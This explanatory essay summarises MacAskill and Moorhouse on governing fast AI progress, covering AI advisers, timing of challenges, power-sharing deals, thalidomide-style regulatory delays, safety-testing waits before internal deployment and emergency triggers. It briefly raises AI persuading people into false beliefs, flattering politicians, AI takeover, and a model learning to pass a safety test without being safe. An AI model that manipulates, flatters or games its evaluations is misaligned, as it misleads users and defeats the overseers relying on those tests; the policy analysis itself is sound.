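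There is some evidence that talking to an AI can improve people's judgement. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. But a system that can talk people out of a false belief could presumably talk them into one. Politicians may also want advice that flatters them, since many already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty.

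Officials' access to AI is a simpler problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that in early 2025, British and American officials who worked on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. They recommend changing the purchasing and security rules and training staff before officials urgently need AI advice.

A government could remove the delay by letting AI make the decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that competition would push countries toward this, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind. AI advice can make human decisions several times faster, but a hundredfold speed-up would require people to hand most decisions to AI.

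### What can wait for better AI

Some people argue that only one problem needs attention now. If superintelligence turns out to be aligned, it can solve the others, and if it does not, the others will hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, but not where a danger comes before the AI that could help with it, or where the chance to act will disappear:

| Challenge | When to act | Reason |
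|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drug molecules by hand | Later | AI will soon do far more of it |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly later, with a few experts now | It will probably arrive late |
| AI takeover and highly destructive weapons | Now | They could come before AI that can protect people |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Now | A group in control of the AI could stop it from helping anyone else |
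| Sharing power between countries | Now | Nobody yet knows who will win the race |
| Rules for using resources in space | Now | New agreements could last for decades |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that uncertainty about who will win gives rivals a reason to share power. If the United States and China each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, both gain by promising to share before either has won. Once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from such a promise. An agreement is still possible if one side is ahead, since the leader could ask for a larger share. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a country with superintelligence might break its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult.

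Governments can sometimes postpone the challenge instead of solving it. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until most of the world approves. Superintelligent advisers could later help write permanent rules. Postponement works well for star systems because nobody can reach them soon, but it would be much harder for a weapon that a small laboratory could make.

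### When slow institutions protect people

Slow institutions delay the response to new technology, but they can also save lives by delaying its use. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence of safety. In late 1961, doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but there were fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, where doctors had received it only as samples.

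Kelsey only had to keep the drug out of general use until somebody else discovered the danger. A superintelligence could invent a thousand drugs in a week, but hospitals could not give them to millions of people until regulators had approved them. Similarly, an AI could not control a power grid until the operator had installed it.

Such delays could become more useful as research speeds up. If safety work also speeds up tenfold and does not depend on slow experiments, researchers could do in 60 days what once would have taken 600. Anthropic's wait lets staff use the new model for safety and security work from the start, which gives that work a temporary advantage. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with a 10-day wait and possibly extending it to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as failures that arise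 only when many agents work together or when a task runs for a long time.

The rule could also tie the wait to a condition, such as passing a test, instead of a number of days. Unlike a reporting deadline, a condition doesn't become less effective when research speeds up. But a clever enough model might learn to pass the test without being safe, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to accept the result.

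Slow institutions don't protect against discoveries that can do harm without anyone's approval. A method for breaking a code works, and a pathogen spreads, whether or not a regulator has approved it. Suppose researchers produce ten major inventions a year, and one in a hundred can cause a disaster without approval. The world then faces one such invention every ten years. If research speeds up a hundredfold, it faces ten a year, even if regulators hold back every invention that needs their permission.

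In those cases, slowness mostly hurts the defenders, because attackers can ignore the rules. Speeding up every approval would help the defenders but would also remove the protection that saved many American children from thalidomide. A better option is to make the slow decisions about emergencies in advance. A legislature could decide now which emergency powers will exist, who may use them and when they expire, so that the response could start within hours.

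MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger for such measures, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance may seem too small to justify action. Anthropic could be close to this point. By the company's own figures, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from almost nothing in February. That is not quite the same measure, but if the share rose by the same amount in the next six months, it would pass 50% in February 2027, two months before the limits in SB 27 would begin.
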